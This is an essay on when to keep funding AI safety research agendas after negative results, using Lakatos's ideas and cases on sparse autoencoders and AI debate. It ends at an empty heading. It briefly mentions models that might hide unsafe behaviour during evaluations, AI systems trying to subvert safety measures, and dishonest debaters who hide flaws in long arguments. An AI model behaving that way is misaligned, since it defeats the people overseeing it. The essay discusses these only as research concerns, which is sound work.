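# How long to protect an unproven AI safety research agenda from early negative results

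## What is being decided when a research agenda is protected

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines AI safety broadly, as the field that seeks to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Most of the field's technical work belongs to research agendas, which are lines of work that each grow out of a central idea about how to make AI systems safe or how to understand them. Young agendas usually fail some of their early tests. The team then has to decide whether to carry on, and its funders have to decide whether to keep paying, usually before anyone knows whether the central idea is wrong or the problem was only in how the team tested it.

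A recent case comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept a person could recognise. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had put a lot of work into the method and wanted to know whether it was useful outside interpretability. They tested it on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards) that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, which computes a weighted sum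 of the activations using weights that researchers fit to labelled examples.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector built on a single latent could not fit the training data at all. One built on about twenty latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team suspected that its autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data, and training them on more closed about half the gap.

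Smith and colleagues then paused fundamental work on autoencoders. They called their experiment disheartening but not enough on its own to change course, and other papers had reported similar disappointments. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines gave similar results even on tasks where autoencoders had at first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets. (Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both that paper and the DeepMind write-up, so the two results are less independent than they look.) The DeepMind team kept autoencoders as a tool and was open to resuming fundamental work if somebody made real progress on their core flaws, because "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

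The interpretability researcher agarriga drew a different conclusion in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. The post reports that autoencoders did not help at all in the author's own research, but it still urges the field to keep trying to get them right, arguing that nobody can fully understand how a language model thinks without finding its concepts.

The DeepMind finding is a negative result, meaning a test in which an agenda's prediction fails or its method does no better than a simpler one. The autoencoders worked to some degree, but the result still counts as negative because a simpler tool worked better. Protection, which agarriga recommends, means continuing to work on or fund an agenda after a negative result, with its central idea unchanged. Protection can be partial, as when DeepMind's team withdrew most of its support but still thought that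 some people should continue the work.

### The Duhem problem and Lakatos's vocabulary

The difficulty that Smith and colleagues ran into is an old one, and it bears the name of the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Nobody can derive a testable prediction from a central claim alone. Let H be the central claim, A₁ to Aₙ the auxiliary hypotheses (the further assumptions that a tester needs to get from H to something observable), and O the predicted observation. Then:

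- If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O.
- Not O. Therefore at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

The inference is valid, and it goes no further than that. Logic gives no hint about which of the assumptions to blame.

In the DeepMind case, H is roughly the claim that a model's activations break down into recognisable concepts that a sparse autoencoder can find. O is the prediction that a detector built on a few latents will handle unfamiliar jailbreaks at least as well as an ordinary linear probe. One auxiliary hypothesis is that the autoencoder's training data contained enough chat, which the team was able to check and did. Another is that the model has a single concept of harmful intent. If it does not, the autoencoder may have worked as intended while the probe picked up a useful mixture of many concepts, a possibility that Smith and colleagues left open.

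The philosopher Imre Lakatos built a theory of reasonable persistence around this gap. He was revising Karl Popper's view that scientists ought to reject a theory once observation has refuted it, which he thought would condemn too much good science (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). For example, if the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Nobody could detect this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. Astronomers kept the theory anyway, and in 1838 their instruments became good enough to detect the shift.

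So Lakatos appraised whole research programmes. This was his term for a series of theories that share a hard core, the central claims that nobody can give up without giving up the programme. A small domestic mystery is the easiest way to learn his other terms.

Suppose a cat has stopped eating its breakfast, and its owner thinks somebody in the street is feeding it. That claim is the hard core. It makes no specific prediction until the owner adds auxiliary hypotheses, such as that the man at number 12 is feeding the cat and that he puts food out in the evening. These form the protective belt. The owner watches number 12 for an evening and no cat comes. Lakatos's negative heuristic is the rule that people in the programme should respond to such a failure by revising the belt and keeping the hard core, so the owner supposes a different house or hour. The positive heuristic is the programme's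 plan for improving its auxiliary hypotheses, which here is to try the houses in order and then tie a note to the cat's collar.

Whether this is plain stubbornness depends on what the revisions add. Suppose the owner now suspects the nurse at number 15. The cat should then eat its breakfast during the week she is on holiday, which nobody had any other reason to expect. If it does, the programme is progressive, meaning that its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. If each failed watch produces only an excuse (he must have seen someone at the window), the programme is degenerating. Such an excuse is ad hoc, meaning that it saves the claim from the failed test but adds nothing anyone could test independently.

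Lakatos held that a degenerating programme may recover, and he pleaded for leniency towards young programmes. Paul Feyerabend objected that such standards have no force without a time limit. A reasonable person can also protect a hard core that turns out to be false. Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and astronomers could find no unseen body to account for it. They kept Newton's theory for decades, until Einstein's replaced it, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so.

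### Working on an idea and relying on it

Philosophers of science distinguish pursuing an idea, which means working on it, from accepting it, which means believing it or relying on it. Protecting a research agenda is a decision about pursuit, so a funder can renew a grant while thinking that the agenda's central idea is probably wrong.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* applies the distinction to autoencoders. It says that people with a promising direction may reasonably continue with a more ambitious version of the method, but should not confuse this with believing that current autoencoders are great.

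Accepting a research agenda's claims should take more evidence than deciding to pursue it. An agenda is worth pursuing if there is a fair chance of learning something useful. For acceptance in AI safety, the bar should be far higher, and Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that people should scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false. Navaie draws a comparison with commercial aviation, where designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight-hours, but offers the number only as an analogy, since AI safety has no record of past failures from which to calculate one. This standard is hard to dispute when deciding which claims to rely on, but using it to decide what to work on would end nearly every young agenda, including any that would have gone on to produce the evidence. Navaie's proposed code is about how researchers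 document, check and rely on safety claims, and mostly doesn't cover which agendas they should pursue.

In practice, the line is easy to cross without noticing. A company that has spent two years on a monitoring method will be tempted to rely on it. Independent checking would help, but there may not be much of it. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial study of its central claim. This evidence is weak because the sample is tiny, one person did the coding, and a paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, since replications come later. The count probably understates how much checking happens.

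### The two errors and who pays for them

A decision about protection can go wrong by dropping a sound agenda or by keeping an unsound one. The costs fall on different people.

When a funder drops a sound agenda, the researchers lose their jobs and some of their know-how. The larger loss falls on people who will live with AI systems that the finished method would have made safer. Few people notice this loss at the time, because no one produced the results that would have revealed it.

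The harm from keeping an unsound agenda is easier to see. It uses up money and years of researchers' time that could have gone to rival agendas. Smith and colleagues speculated that the interpretability community had over-invested in autoencoders. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later gave that worry some support in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built an artificial setting in which they knew the true features, and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. If people have meanwhile moved from pursuing the agenda to accepting it, the public also ends up depending on a safeguard that does not work.

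The people who make the decision bear only part of the harm from dropping an agenda too early or protecting it too long. A team with its reputation in an agenda has reason to keep it going, and a funder who must show results at the next renewal has reason to move on, whether or not the agenda is promising.

Navaie argues that the possibility of irreversible harm puts a heavier burden of proof on anyone who claims that a system is safe. This does not justify putting the same burden on an agenda that has just failed a test, because irreversible harm makes it worse both to rely on a bad method and to have abandoned a good one. Deciding whether to pursue the agenda still requires estimating which error is more likely.

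### Why the choice is hard in AI safety

Many agendas aim at systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers test these agendas on stand-ins. Smith and colleagues ran their probes on a small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data for part of their study, which is reasonable because nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check an autoencoder against. Every stand-in adds another auxiliary hypothesis to the Duhem problem, namely that the stand-in resembles the real target in the respect that matters.

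Researchers disagree widely about how far to trust that hypothesis. The extreme views are that a method that works on present systems will also work on much more capable ones, and that success on present systems gives no information about later ones. To be consistent, anyone who holds the second view has to discount a favourite agenda's successes as heavily as its failures, which people tend to forget. Researchers also cannot simply wait and test the later systems. Navaie points out that they cannot ethically test to failure where failure might mean a catastrophe, and that an advanced model might mask unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so even a pass could mislead.

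The stand-ins also change. Developers replace their leading models every few months, and sometimes the kind of model changes too. When DeepMind's team moved away from autoencoders, one of its new subjects was "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. By the time a team has improved its method, hardly anyone may still use the model that gave the negative result. The team can always use this as an excuse to discount the result, and sometimes the excuse will be valid.

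Copernicus's followers could wait for better telescopes, but an AI safety team may need to deliver before a date nobody knows. Researchers also disagree about whether its work will be needed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. The article's own position is that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

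Dropping a sound but speculative agenda does little harm if current methods suffice, but it could do great harm if they don't and the agenda would have produced something in time. An unknown deadline is therefore a reason to prefer agendas that would yield something useful even if the team had to stop halfway, rather than a straightforward reason for patience or haste.

### Whether alignment research is "pre-paradigmatic"

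Alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is often called "pre-paradigmatic". The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which describes mature sciences as working within a paradigm, a shared stock of concepts, methods and model solutions. *A Newcomer's Guide to the Technical AI Safety Field* applies the term to AI safety as a whole, using a definition from the APA of a science that has not yet reached consensus about its subject matter and how to approach it. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* similarly describes alignment and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what an agent is) as lacking a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods.

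If the label is accurate, it matters a lot for decisions about protecting an agenda, because without agreed standards a team can dismiss almost any failure as the wrong test, and its critics can do the same with almost any success.

The claim has something behind it. Arb Research, in its third annual review of technical AI safety, lists dozens of lines of work, most of them with a theory of change, meaning an account of how the work is supposed to reduce harm. Some of these contradict one another at the root. Iterative alignment, in which developers keep nudging a model by optimising its output, rests on a string of assumptions, one of which is that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Work on AI control starts by supposing that early transformative systems are misaligned and actively trying to subvert the safety measures around them. An experiment that would embarrass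 one of these agendas could be irrelevant to the other. (Arb's reviewers describe themselves as non-specialists in nearly all of it who spent about two hours on each entry, so the review is better evidence of what agendas assume than of how well they are doing.)

However, Dovetail itself adds that researchers largely agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems. People can dispute methods and still recognise a solution. For some problems they also share measurements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They had AI agents devise training methods against ten such failures and judged the results on several safety benchmarks at once, which would make no sense without shared measurements.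 This objection is strong for the behaviour of present models, but much weaker for a future system that might behave well only while someone is measuring it.

The label also suits some parts of the field better than others. Experimental work on existing models looks much like ordinary science, with baselines, held-out data and results that other groups can repeat. Conceptual work on hypothetical systems has far less of this. Kuhn's scheme may also fit the whole field poorly, because he drew it from sciences that aim to discover how the world works, whereas AI safety aims to get something built that stays safe.

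Accepting the label protects an agenda less than one might hope. On Kuhn's account, a paradigm gains its status by doing better than its competitors on a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute. The DeepMind team tested autoencoders in roughly this way, comparing them fairly with the simplest rival on a task that people outside interpretability cared about. A team whose agenda fails such a test can reasonably dispute the task or the comparison, but saying that the field is young doesn't challenge either one.

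## Separating the central claims from the auxiliary assumptions

Auxiliary hypotheses make an agenda's central claim testable, but they also protect it, because researchers blame them instead of the claim when a test fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "rather paradoxical part" for them to play in Lakatos's method.

Some of these assumptions are about how the instruments work. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagined astronomers who test a theory of gravity on distant bodies that only a radio telescope can detect. If the measured positions contradict the theory, they have to decide whether to blame the theory of gravity or the theory of how the telescope works. In AI safety the instrument is often a benchmark, a paid rater or another AI model, and people usually understand it much less well than astronomers understand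 telescopes.

Lakatos also pointed out that scientists never write out all their premises. Sometimes they notice one only after a test fails. A team therefore can't list every assumption, but it can list enough to make it harder to blame a convenient one after seeing the result.

### One move, made for Uranus and then for Mercury

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus kept straying from the orbit astronomers had calculated using Newton's laws. Some wondered whether gravity worked differently so far from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the law of gravity and gave up a less central assumption, that astronomers already knew of every large body in the region. Each used the deviations to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be. In 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, searched where Le Verrier had predicted and found Neptune within about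 a degree of that position.

Mercury's orbit also failed to match Newton's theory. The point of the orbit nearest the sun slowly moves around the sun, and Le Verrier showed that it moves slightly faster than the theory allows, even after counting the pull of the other known planets. In 1859 he proposed that there was unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, and the suspected planet came to be called Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it, but none of the sightings held up. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity explained the extra motion without another planet, so this time the error was in the hard core, Newton's theory itself.

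In 1859 nobody could have told Le Verrier's proposal of Vulcan apart from his earlier proposal of Neptune by looking at the reasoning. Both times he kept Newtonian gravity, gave up the auxiliary assumption that astronomers knew of every body affecting the orbit, and proposed something that other people could look for. If anything, the second proposal deserved more confidence, because the first had succeeded.

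Astronomers could still work out in advance roughly where Vulcan should be and how hard it would be to see. A small body close to the sun is visible only during an eclipse or when it crosses the sun's face, so a failed search for Vulcan was weaker evidence than a failed search for Neptune would have been. Astronomers could also have said what they would suspect next if the searches kept failing. They could then have judged how much each failed search should worry them, though they could not have concluded that Newton was wrong.

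In his lectures, Lakatos used an imaginary version of the story, which shows that a clever team can always find another assumption to blame for a failed prediction. A planet strays from its predicted path, so the astronomers propose a small unseen neighbour. No telescope finds it, so they propose that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, and send up a satellite to look for the cloud. The satellite finds no cloud, so they question the theory behind its instruments. Lakatos thought this could be excellent science, since each proposal predicts something new, provided that some of the predictions come true along the way.

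Some Newtonians proposed changing the mathematical form of the law of gravity rather than treating it as untouchable. *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal* (Leslie Allan, 2016) credits this point to the philosopher Alan Musgrave. Allan's own explanation is that the law survived because changing it would have sacrificed too much understanding. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, as do light and radiant heat when they spread over larger spheres. A slightly different law might have fitted one planet better, but it would have left that shared pattern unexplained. On this view, a claim belongs to the core because a lot of other understanding depends on it, which gives a team a better reason to protect it than having declared it off limits.

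### What to write down before the test

A team can do most of the sorting on a single page, dated and shared with its funder before anyone runs the experiment. The page needs four entries:

1. The core, in a sentence or two, including which AI systems, questions and people it covers.
2. Each auxiliary hypothesis that the team can think of, with a way to check it separately from the main test.
3. The stand-in task, and the respect in which it has to resemble the real one.
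4. The order in which the team will revise its assumptions if the prediction fails, and the result that would make it question the core.

Being able to check an auxiliary assumption separately matters most. DeepMind's team suspected that a shortage of chat data had contributed to the failure. It tested this by training new autoencoders and learned how much of the failure the shortage did not explain. An assumption that nobody can check until a much more capable model exists may be just as likely to be false, but researchers who blame it for a negative result won't know for years whether they are right.

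It makes sense to revise first the assumptions that are easy to check and that little else depends on. The team's prior confidence in each assumption also matters, and can go into a probability calculation. Planning the order in advance has a precedent in Newton's work, as Lakatos describes it. Newton first worked out his theory for a single point-like planet going round a fixed point-like sun. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, gave all the bodies size, set them spinning and let the planets pull on one another. He knew that the early models were false and could foresee most of the difficulties. He would have learned very little from an observation that contradicted the first model, because he already meant to replace it.

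### Debate, as its inventors set it out

AI safety by debate is a good agenda to try this on because its inventors wrote down an unusual amount at the start and other people have been testing it ever since. Developers often train AI systems by having people judge their answers and rewarding the better ones, which stops working once the answers are too hard for people to judge. To address this, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

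Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge does not have to survey every fact about both places, because each debater has a reason to raise the most damaging point against the other.

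Irving and colleagues stated the agenda's core claim as follows: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They added that only experiments could show whether this holds in a particular setting, so the claim needs to be more specific before it can serve as a hard core. A fair version would be that researchers can find a form of the game in which honesty wins on the questions that matter, with judges much weaker than the debaters.

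Their mathematical argument replaces the human judge with a simple algorithm H, which runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and computer scientists treat that as a rough mark of what is feasible. The number of turns then determines how hard a question the judge can settle:

- With no debate, the judge computes H(q) directly from the question q. This covers the class of problems called P.
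- With one statement x from one debater, the answer is yes if some x exists that makes H(q, x) true. This covers NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody supplies them.
- With a statement x and a reply y, the answer is yes if some x exists such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y.
- With a number of turns that grows polynomially, perfect debaters can settle anything in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

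Counting prime numbers shows why this works. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a billion and how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. The judge only has to do some addition and one primality test. Alice cannot win with a false total if Bob always knows which half has the wrong count, but that assumption later caused a lot of trouble.

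The paper includes a long section of reasons to worry. Most of them are easy to restate as auxiliary hypotheses, each with its own sign of failure.

| Auxiliary hypothesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Judges can set aside what they already believe | The debater who agrees with the judge's first opinion keeps winning |
| Judges can follow a debate down to a step they can check | Judges do no better with the debate than without it |
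| The honest debater can locate the flaw in a false argument | The honest debater knows the answer is wrong but cannot say where |
| One line of argument can settle a question that rests on many pieces of evidence | Honest debaters lose mainly on questions of this kind |
| Judges settle on an opinion before the debate ends | Each new statement swings the judge back again |
| Training leads to honest play and stays there | Debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and start lying again |
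| A debater who knows more than the judge can stand in for one who thinks better | Debate helps with hidden facts but not with hard reasoning |

The stand-in in the final row was needed because in 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacked. They also suggested remedies for several of the other problems, such as taking a majority vote among judges to reduce the effect of prior beliefs. They did not say in what order to revise the assumptions, or what result would make them give up the central claim.

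Their one formal experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that they had trained to recognise a digit from only six pixels, or four. Two debaters, one honest and one dishonest, saw the full image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. With six random pixels the judge was right 59.4% of the time, and with six pixels from a debate the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

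The gains depended heavily on a rule requiring the liar to name a digit at the start and stick to it. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The experiment also revealed an assumption that few people would have listed. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could not point to a dark gap to prove that a digit was not an 8.

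This tested the central claim with nearly everything else made easy. The debaters chose each move with a search program that ran 10,000 simulated games and had full access to the judge, so the result has no bearing on whether training produces good debaters or on human judges. Irving and colleagues also set up a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but they played only informally.

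### When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

The first serious trouble came from debates between people about physics problems. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a series of these debates, in which the judges were also human and found the problems hard.

Many things went wrong early on, and the team fixed most of them by changing the rules. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the team made both sides state explicit claims and then pick one to examine. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Against that, the team introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that does not know how the argument went on. (An AI system can be copied. With humans, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate had to stand in.)

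One fix changed how debaters were scored on probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. Such claims turn out true 98 times in 100, and each time the exaggerator looks more accurate than the honest debater who said 98%. Simply rewarding the winner therefore rewarded exaggeration, so the team switched to a scoring rule under which debaters do best by stating what they really believe.

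Workers hired online also made poor judges, apparently because they were careless or weak at critical reasoning. The team began to accept only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be careful but still need help. All of these changes were repairs to the protective belt, and each addressed a fault the team had observed.

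Then they found a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simplified example uses an enormous number that is not prime. The honest debater can show this with a standard test, which reveals that factors exist without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but anyone who could always tell which one could factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

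The trick works in general. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then defends both A and the claim that A implies F. Exactly one of these is false, but an honest debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The dishonest debater can then split each claim in the same way, which gives four claims, still with exactly one false. After k rounds there are 2^k claims, and a judge who checks one at random finds the flaw with probability 1/2^k, which is one in 1,024 after ten rounds.

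Honest arguments can also be long and easy to break, so the judge cannot simply distrust long arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They report no win rates, and according to the discussion under the post, nobody had systematically tried the transcripts on other experts.

This result challenged the 2018 proof's assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, a difficulty Irving and others had raised years earlier. Nobody had expected real debaters to have unlimited power, but the team had hoped that clever ones could work through a huge argument by examining small parts of it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with limited debaters, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to the class MA, roughly the questions whose proofs are short enough to write out and check. For those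 questions, the two sides might as well write out their whole arguments and have someone check them for mistakes.

A defender of debate can attribute some of the failure to the stand-in, which was people debating physics problems. The problems were hard and counterintuitive, and people who can solve such a problem one way often cannot assess another way of solving it. The debaters also could not settle a dispute by running an experiment, as physicists usually do. Both suspicions are reasonable, and repeating the debates with stronger physicists or with questions that allow measurements could test them. Until then, they don't remove the problem, because the construction does not depend on physics.

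Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) worked on the assumption about computing power in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which Irving and colleagues had listed as an open problem in 2018.

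A polynomial number of steps can still be far too many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation that people cannot follow, while the version people can follow is too long for the system to write out. The debaters then have to break the problem into smaller and smaller pieces and examine only some of them, but natural ways of doing this make obfuscated arguments possible again.

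In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras answered with prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how probable each one is. The estimator never has to find the hidden flaw. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents the work as a response to dishonest debaters who, with little effort, set their opponents an intractable problem. The guarantee now requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that its conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities.

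Researchers disagreed about how much this should change views on obfuscation. The theorists have replaced the plainly false assumption of unlimited computing power with one that may be true of many real arguments. This is an improvement because people can now test the assumption by collecting arguments from law, medicine or engineering and checking how many are stable. If hardly any are, the original problem remains in practice.

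### When debate does not help the judge

A separate line of experiments tests whether debate makes judges more accurate. In an early one, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), workers had one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer when they answered difficult multiple-choice questions. The arguments did not help, and about a quarter of the workers mistrusted them.

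The team then followed a procedure close to the one above. They suggested one specific explanation, that the two arguments had been independent, so neither rebutted the other. They proposed a debate with more turns as the next test. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran that test in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding a round of counter-arguments. People did about as well with the arguments as without them, and the team concluded that debate is not a helpful format for questions of this kind.

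The second null result is more informative than the first because it nearly rules out a specific explanation for the first failure, the lack of counter-arguments. A defender who relied on that explanation can't use it again, though they could still say that two turns are too few or that reading comprehension is the wrong task.

Later experiments compared debate with a different baseline and had better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline, called consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes that paper's experiments and those of Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024), which together used human and AI judges. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant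 had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the human consultancies, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

These results don't overturn those of 2022, because the two sets of experiments measure different things. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with having no arguments at all, while the newer experiments compared it with consultancy. Beating consultancy shows that an opponent makes an unreliable adviser less dangerous, which is useful to know if people are going to take advice from AI systems anyway. But debate could beat consultancy and still leave the judge no better off than with no advice.

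Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but gave mixed results on tasks with no hidden text. This counts against using debaters who know more than the judge as a stand-in for debaters who reason better. Debate is easier to judge when the judge lacks only facts, because a debater can quote the passage that settles the question, whereas a long chain of reasoning contains no such passage.

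The newest human experiments are more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges. All of them used the same subject matter, ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. The paper also covers tests of groups of judges, much as Irving and colleagues suggested eight years earlier. Debate improved people's judgments, and those who had been less confident improved more. The weaker AI models showed no comparable gain in most settings, and their results ranged from significant improvements to declines in accuracy.

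The weak performance of AI judges matters for two reasons. First, many results about debate come from AI judges because they are cheap, and a failure with a current AI judge may be weak evidence about what would happen with a human one. Second, the agenda itself needs AI judges. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too scarce to judge every debate, so they planned to train models to predict human verdicts. A model trained for that job might do better than one that simply receives a transcript and a question, so the plan could still work, but researchers should not assume that it will.

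Irving and colleagues worried most about human bias, and that worry remains. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) held the evidence, stance and conclusion of each turn fixed and varied only how the debater connected them. This is a sensible way to separate what a debater argues from how it sounds, and the paper concludes that cognitive biases do compromise debate. That seems to conflict with the gains other people made in the same year, but both may be right, since judges can become more accurate on average and still be swayed by a debater who knows which phrasing works.

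Debate was meant to help train AI systems, but most of these experiments used it to help someone answer a question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) returns to the original purpose by using a weak judge's verdicts as the reward for a stronger model. The judge sees the problem and a proposed answer, and in the debate condition also sees a critic's response. The paper reports that debate helped. It also describes a 2025 experiment that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. At a fixed gap in playing strength, debate had the highest success rate of the four, but all four rates fell as the stronger system improved. That decline is a problem for the central claim that debate can produce honest answers far beyond the judge's own abilities.

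So far these are all decisions about whether to pursue the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented example of a leading AI company using debate or similar oversight protocols in production. The closest thing to an argument for relying on debate may be *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, so writing one requires people to state the assumptions a deployment would depend on.

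### How the procedure goes wrong

A written list of claims and assumptions is of little use if it leaves out the central claim. Allan notes that Lakatos thought historians could identify a programme's hard core only with hindsight, and that Feyerabend saw room for arbitrary choices even then. A working team, unlike historians, can say what its own core is, but its members may not agree. One person may work on sparse autoencoders because they believe that models store recognisable concepts, while a colleague may only want a better detector of harmful prompts. The DeepMind result counts against the second person's hope far more than the first's. It would help if several members wrote down the core separately before the test and compared their answers.

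An agenda's central claim can also become narrower. In 2018 the hope was that debate could verify any answer with an argument that people could follow step by step, however large the argument was. After the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano thought the argument had to be fairly small, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They announced the change, gave their reasons, and admitted that many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments, which is a large concession for a method meant to supervise very capable systems.

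A team can reasonably narrow a claim that was too broad. But if it does so after every failure and keeps using the old name, it may end up with a claim that would never have attracted funding by itself. An unannounced move from "honest answers far beyond the judge's ability" to "better than one unreliable adviser" would be an example. Keeping dated versions of the central claims side by side lets a funder see the change and ask whether the latest version would still serve the purpose that justified the grant.

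Finally, the auxiliary assumptions can be so flexible that no result counts against any claim. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) defend the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. They describe the core of their programme as a language for stating theories rather than a single hypothesis that a test could refute. Adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to mislead a network, can fool these models in ways that they do not fool people. Critics take this as evidence that the models are wrong, but Doerig and colleagues take it as a sign that the models lack some mechanism that better ones will need.

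They may well be right, and they accept that researchers should abandon a core once it becomes too cumbersome to preserve. But a sign that a mechanism is missing is only useful if somebody then identifies the mechanism, adds it and finds that the model behaves more like a brain. This kind of core would be a poor choice for a safety agenda anyway, because a developer cannot rely on a language to keep a system honest.

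Defenders of debate could easily use its auxiliary assumptions to explain away any failed experiment. They can blame inattentive judges, weak debaters, too few turns or an unsuitable task, and each of these has been a fair complaint at some point. Two rules would make this harder. First, before each experiment, the team would name at least one result that would make it either question the central claims or stop using a particular excuse. Second, once a separate test has found that an assumption holds, the team could not blame that assumption again without new evidence.

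The rules should let a team add to its list, because Lakatos's "etc." means that some assumptions will turn up late. Barnes and Christiano could hardly have known beforehand that their physics questions were ambiguous enough for debaters to argue about the wording. When they found out, they had someone who had not seen the debate answer questions about what the problem meant. A late addition is acceptable if the team records its date and tests it separately, which also keeps it from being ad hoc.

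## How far a negative result should lower confidence

Once a team has listed its assumptions, it still has to decide how much a failed prediction should lower its confidence in each of them. The philosopher Jon Dorling published a method for calculating this in 1979. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) simplifies the method and applies it to more cases. The method is Bayesian, meaning it treats confidence as a probability and revises it according to how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false.

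### Dorling's calculation

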